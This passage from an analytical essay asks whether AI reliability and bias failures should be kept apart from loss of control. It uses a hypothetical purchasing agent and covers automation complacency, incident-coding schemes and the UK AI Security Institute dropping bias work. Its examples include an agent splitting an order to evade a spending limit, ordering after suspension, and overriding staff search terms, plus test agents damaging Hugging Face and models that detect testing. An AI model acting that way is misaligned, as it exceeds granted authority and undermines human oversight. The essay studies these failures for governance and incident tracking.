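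A third scenario is harder to reconcile with a strict separation of the two risks. The agent finds patterns that predict plots better than the search terms staff chose, and it stops using those terms. When staff notice and make it use them again, it misses more plots. This is a control failure because the agent exceeded its authority, but restoring control makes the system less reliable.

Bias can also weaken control. Chin and colleagues divide a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and list distortion and bias among the ways sensing can fail. If the monitor performs poorly on one dialect, it may treat speakers of that dialect unfairly, and it also gives the agency a worse view of what its agent does with their messages.

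How far this undermines the separation depends on what "loss of control" means. In STAMP, people have lost control whenever a system leaves its safety limits, so the two categories overlap partly by definition. Under the EU Code's definition, the agency could still modify the agent and shut it down, but it is doubtful that staff were "reliably" directing it. Barrett and colleagues also set alignment aside and study only one simple control loop during operation, with no interaction between agents.

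Their analysis does show that investigators can't infer the cause of a failure from its category. Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pure malfunctions. But categories can be useful even when causes overlap, just as a building needs both electrical inspections and fire drills even though a wiring fault can start a fire.

### When people stop checking

Control can also weaken because a system works well. In what Bengio calls "passive" loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop overseeing a system because they strongly trust it and nobody requires them to check. Uuk and colleagues add that competition can push organisations to delegate. Passive loss of control doesn't require the system to work against oversight, as it does in the "active" kind.

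Suppose the repair firm's old agent gets 5% of orders wrong and the manager catches 90% of the mistakes, so 0.5% of all orders go through with a mistake. The firm buys a better agent that gets only 1% wrong. The manager now rarely finds a mistake, starts skimming, and catches only 20% of the mistakes. The share of all orders that go through with a mistake rises to 0.8%, even though the new agent makes a fifth as many mistakes.

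This result depends on how much her attention falls. If she still caught more than half of the mistakes, the firm would receive fewer wrong parts than before. But any loss of attention lets more unauthorised purchases through, because the new agent makes them as often as the old one did. If they make up 0.2% of both agents' orders and she catches them at the same rates as mistakes, the share that gets through rises from 0.02% to 0.16%.

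There is evidence that people's attention and skills decline when they work with AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. In a clinical study, after several months of working with AI, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

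Experienced software developers take shortcuts too. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), some assume that a coding agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar decline, called "oversight saturation", when agents work faster than people can review. Reviewers trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests for approval, and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This decline can begin long before reviewers miss a particular failure.

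These findings support the mechanism, but they do not show how often it leads to a serious loss of control. An annotation task is also very different from running a company or a power grid.

Keeping the categories apart makes passive loss of control easy to miss. Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 chapter on loss of control to the active kind. In a footnote, they refer readers to a section on human autonomy, which is grouped under systemic risks rather than with reliability and loss of control. A company organized the same way might have one team measuring errors and another testing the off switch, but nobody checking whether reviewers still read what they approve.

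The repair firm could fix this without merging the categories. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. The firm could slip a few wrong or unauthorised orders into the manager's queue each month and count how many she catches.

### Failures that nobody owns

If the purchasing agent worked for a much larger company and split an order to avoid asking a manager, the quality team would see that the right parts arrived, and the security team would find no intruder. A loss-of-control team, if there is one, might be looking for catastrophes, not for what Stix and colleagues call a deviation. Each team could reasonably say that the problem belongs to another.

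Barrett and colleagues describe a similar gap at an earlier stage, where safety limits may be missing because no single organisation feels responsible for setting them, or because nobody knows which limits suit a new capability. AISI had something like this problem when it gave test agents internet access without telling them to leave real people alone.

Governments have begun to take responsibility for the severe cases. On 12 October 2026 the British government announced that it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). But a national emergency team will not hear about a split order for bearings, or about most of the incidents that could give early warning of something worse.

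Defenders of separation can reply that the gap comes from having too few categories. A company could adopt "unauthorised actions" from Singapore's framework as a category and assign it to a particular team. This works, but each new category also creates new boundaries that people can dispute.

A simpler rule would make whoever grants a permission responsible for investigating when an agent exceeds it. At the repair firm, that is whoever set the 500-pound limit. The rule would also give people a reason to grant less access, since they would have to investigate any breach. But someone who gave an agent too much freedom may not want to record what it did, so a second person should be able to see the logs.

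### Britain's AI institute drops bias

AISI is the clearest case where separating the two may have led to neglect. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for AISI's evaluations: capabilities that criminals or attackers could use, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. It included biased outputs under effects on society, but even then it had no heading for ordinary errors.

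The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* set out a deliberately broad remit for the institute, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

On 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are easiest to reconcile if the institute had done little about bias before, whatever its founding paper had planned.

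Some experts objected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the division of work in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. His department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance, which covers methods for checking that AI systems are safe and responsible. He also wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves, not only from people misusing them, and that the government could not ignore this. The institute therefore still had a reason to study loss of control, but it stopped working on bias.

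The fairness programme ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle cited it. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) reports that the programme provided just over £465,000 for four projects, all of which found some bias in the systems they examined. In one, researchers asked language models to rank eight CVs that differed only in the applicants' names, 200 times for each job. One model tended to prefer women for a human resources job and men for a senior software job.

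In October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than 250 times the fairness programme's budget. The comparison is rough, because AISI also works on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Britain's equality and data protection regulators can still act against biased systems. But the programme was one of the two efforts Kyle named when explaining why the institute need not cover bias, and it ended within weeks.

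The separation did not make this outcome inevitable, since an institute that covered everything might have spent just as little on bias. Specialists may also do better work when they have a narrower task. The mistake was to rely on a short grant programme to address the risk in the long term. Before a government removes a risk from one body's remit, it should check that another body has the money, staff and time to take it over.

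### Two academic criticisms

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability tests, doubt that loss of control needs special treatment. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and think people can control it with familiar methods such as monitoring, audits, circuit breakers and limits on access.

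In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI system that took its orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. If so, ordinary reliability tests would prevent much of what others fear as loss of control. They consider deception by models an important engineering problem, but not a sign that control is bound to fail. They also worry that policies designed for a hypothetical superintelligence, such as limiting who may develop powerful models, would concentrate power and make society less resilient to ordinary accidents and misuse.

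The incidents of 2026 both support and weaken this argument. Many of the failures behind the attack on Hugging Face were familiar ones, such as poor isolation and a security alert that staff did not act on, so familiar remedies would have helped. But most of the agents ran on an unreleased model and did their damage during a test, before anyone had to decide whether to trust it with real work. A good record in minor jobs is also weaker evidence about a model that can recognise when people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem more convincing about the remedies than about the order in which problems will appear.

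Narayanan and Kapoor do not dismiss the risk of losing control of AI. In late 2025 they wrote a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Kapoor was also a writer of the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

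In "AI Safety for Everyone", published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh warn that linking AI safety too closely to human extinction could exclude researchers with other approaches, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt the extreme scenarios resist safety measures in general. They reviewed several hundred papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of safety research on practical problems in existing systems, such as how to make models resist hostile inputs and how to interpret what they do.

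Their criticism applies more to how people define loss of control than to giving it a separate category. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still want to know whether an agent obeyed its spending limit. But if "loss of control" means only irreversible disasters, sceptics have a reason to ignore everything under that heading.

Kasirzadeh has proposed that existential risk could be "accumulative", which Barrett and colleagues explain as a gradual build-up of threats and vulnerabilities until some trigger causes people to lose control. If that is right, many small reliability failures could together lead to a loss of control that no single failure would cause, and a company that judged each failure separately would miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar process, in which small losses of individual autonomy add up across society, but call it highly speculative.

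### Recording several attributes instead of one category

People who keep incident records could avoid part of the problem by describing each failure in several ways. Two existing schemes show what this might look like.

The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched in 2024, collects risks from many published lists and classifies them by cause and by domain. The classification by cause covers whether a human, an AI system or something else caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The classification by domain has seven broad domains and 24 narrower ones, which match the 24 risks in the Delphi study. It puts "AI pursuing its own goals" and "lack of capability or robustness" in the same broad domain, and discrimination and false information in two others.

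In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 fields, including the severity and type of harm, the people affected, the industry, and the system's task. The OECD also distinguishes an incident, in which harm occurs, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm.

The table applies parts of both schemes to the purchasing agent and adds two questions from the tests for sorting failures. The codings are interpretations, and another coder might choose differently.

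| Field | Variant A: wrong part | Variant B: split order | Variant C: orders after suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT: who or what caused it | AI | AI | AI, or something else if the suspension message never arrived |
| MIT: intended outcome | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| MIT: timing | After deployment | After deployment | After deployment |
| MIT: narrower domain | Lack of capability or robustness | Either that or AI pursuing its own goals | Either that or AI pursuing its own goals |
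| OECD: incident or hazard | Incident, if losing 300 pounds counts as harm | Hazard at most | Hazard, unless the orders cost the firm money |
| OECD: harm to people | None | None | None |
| Added: was the action authorised? | Yes | No | No |
| Added: did an order to stop work? | Nobody gave one | Nobody gave one | No |

The published fields do not distinguish variants B and C very well, because the most informative fields depend on what the agent was trying to do. Each variant has a different pair of answers to the two added questions, and the firm can answer both questions from its logs.

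A record like this can also hold failures that fit more than one label, such as the accidental double order, without anyone having to decide which label matters more. Readers can search the same records for different things. An engineer might look for stop orders that failed, and an equality regulator might look for harm to a particular group.

Recording the extra detail takes work. The Loss of Control Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026. If two people each spent ten minutes classifying every incident, they would need more than 100 hours in total. A language model could do some of this work, but like other automated graders, it would have trouble judging what an agent intended.

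Coders will also disagree. If two people agree on each of the table's eight fields 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across fields, they will produce identical records only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). They might agree more often with a single category, but nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about the agent's intentions.

Even a high rate of agreement can be misleading when an answer is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and each marks ten as unauthorised, but they choose only five of the same ones. They agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them marked. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, which here is 82%:

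kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. A published count of unauthorised actions from these coders would therefore be much less dependable than "90% agreement" suggests. Written limits and examples of borderline cases should raise kappa, and coders could leave the intention field blank until someone has investigated.

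A small firm is unlikely to fill in 29 fields for an incident involving a box of bearings. It could start by recording what happened, who was harmed, whether the action was authorised, and whether any order to stop worked. It would still have to decide whom to call when something goes wrong on a Saturday, but that depends only on whether the agent is still running.
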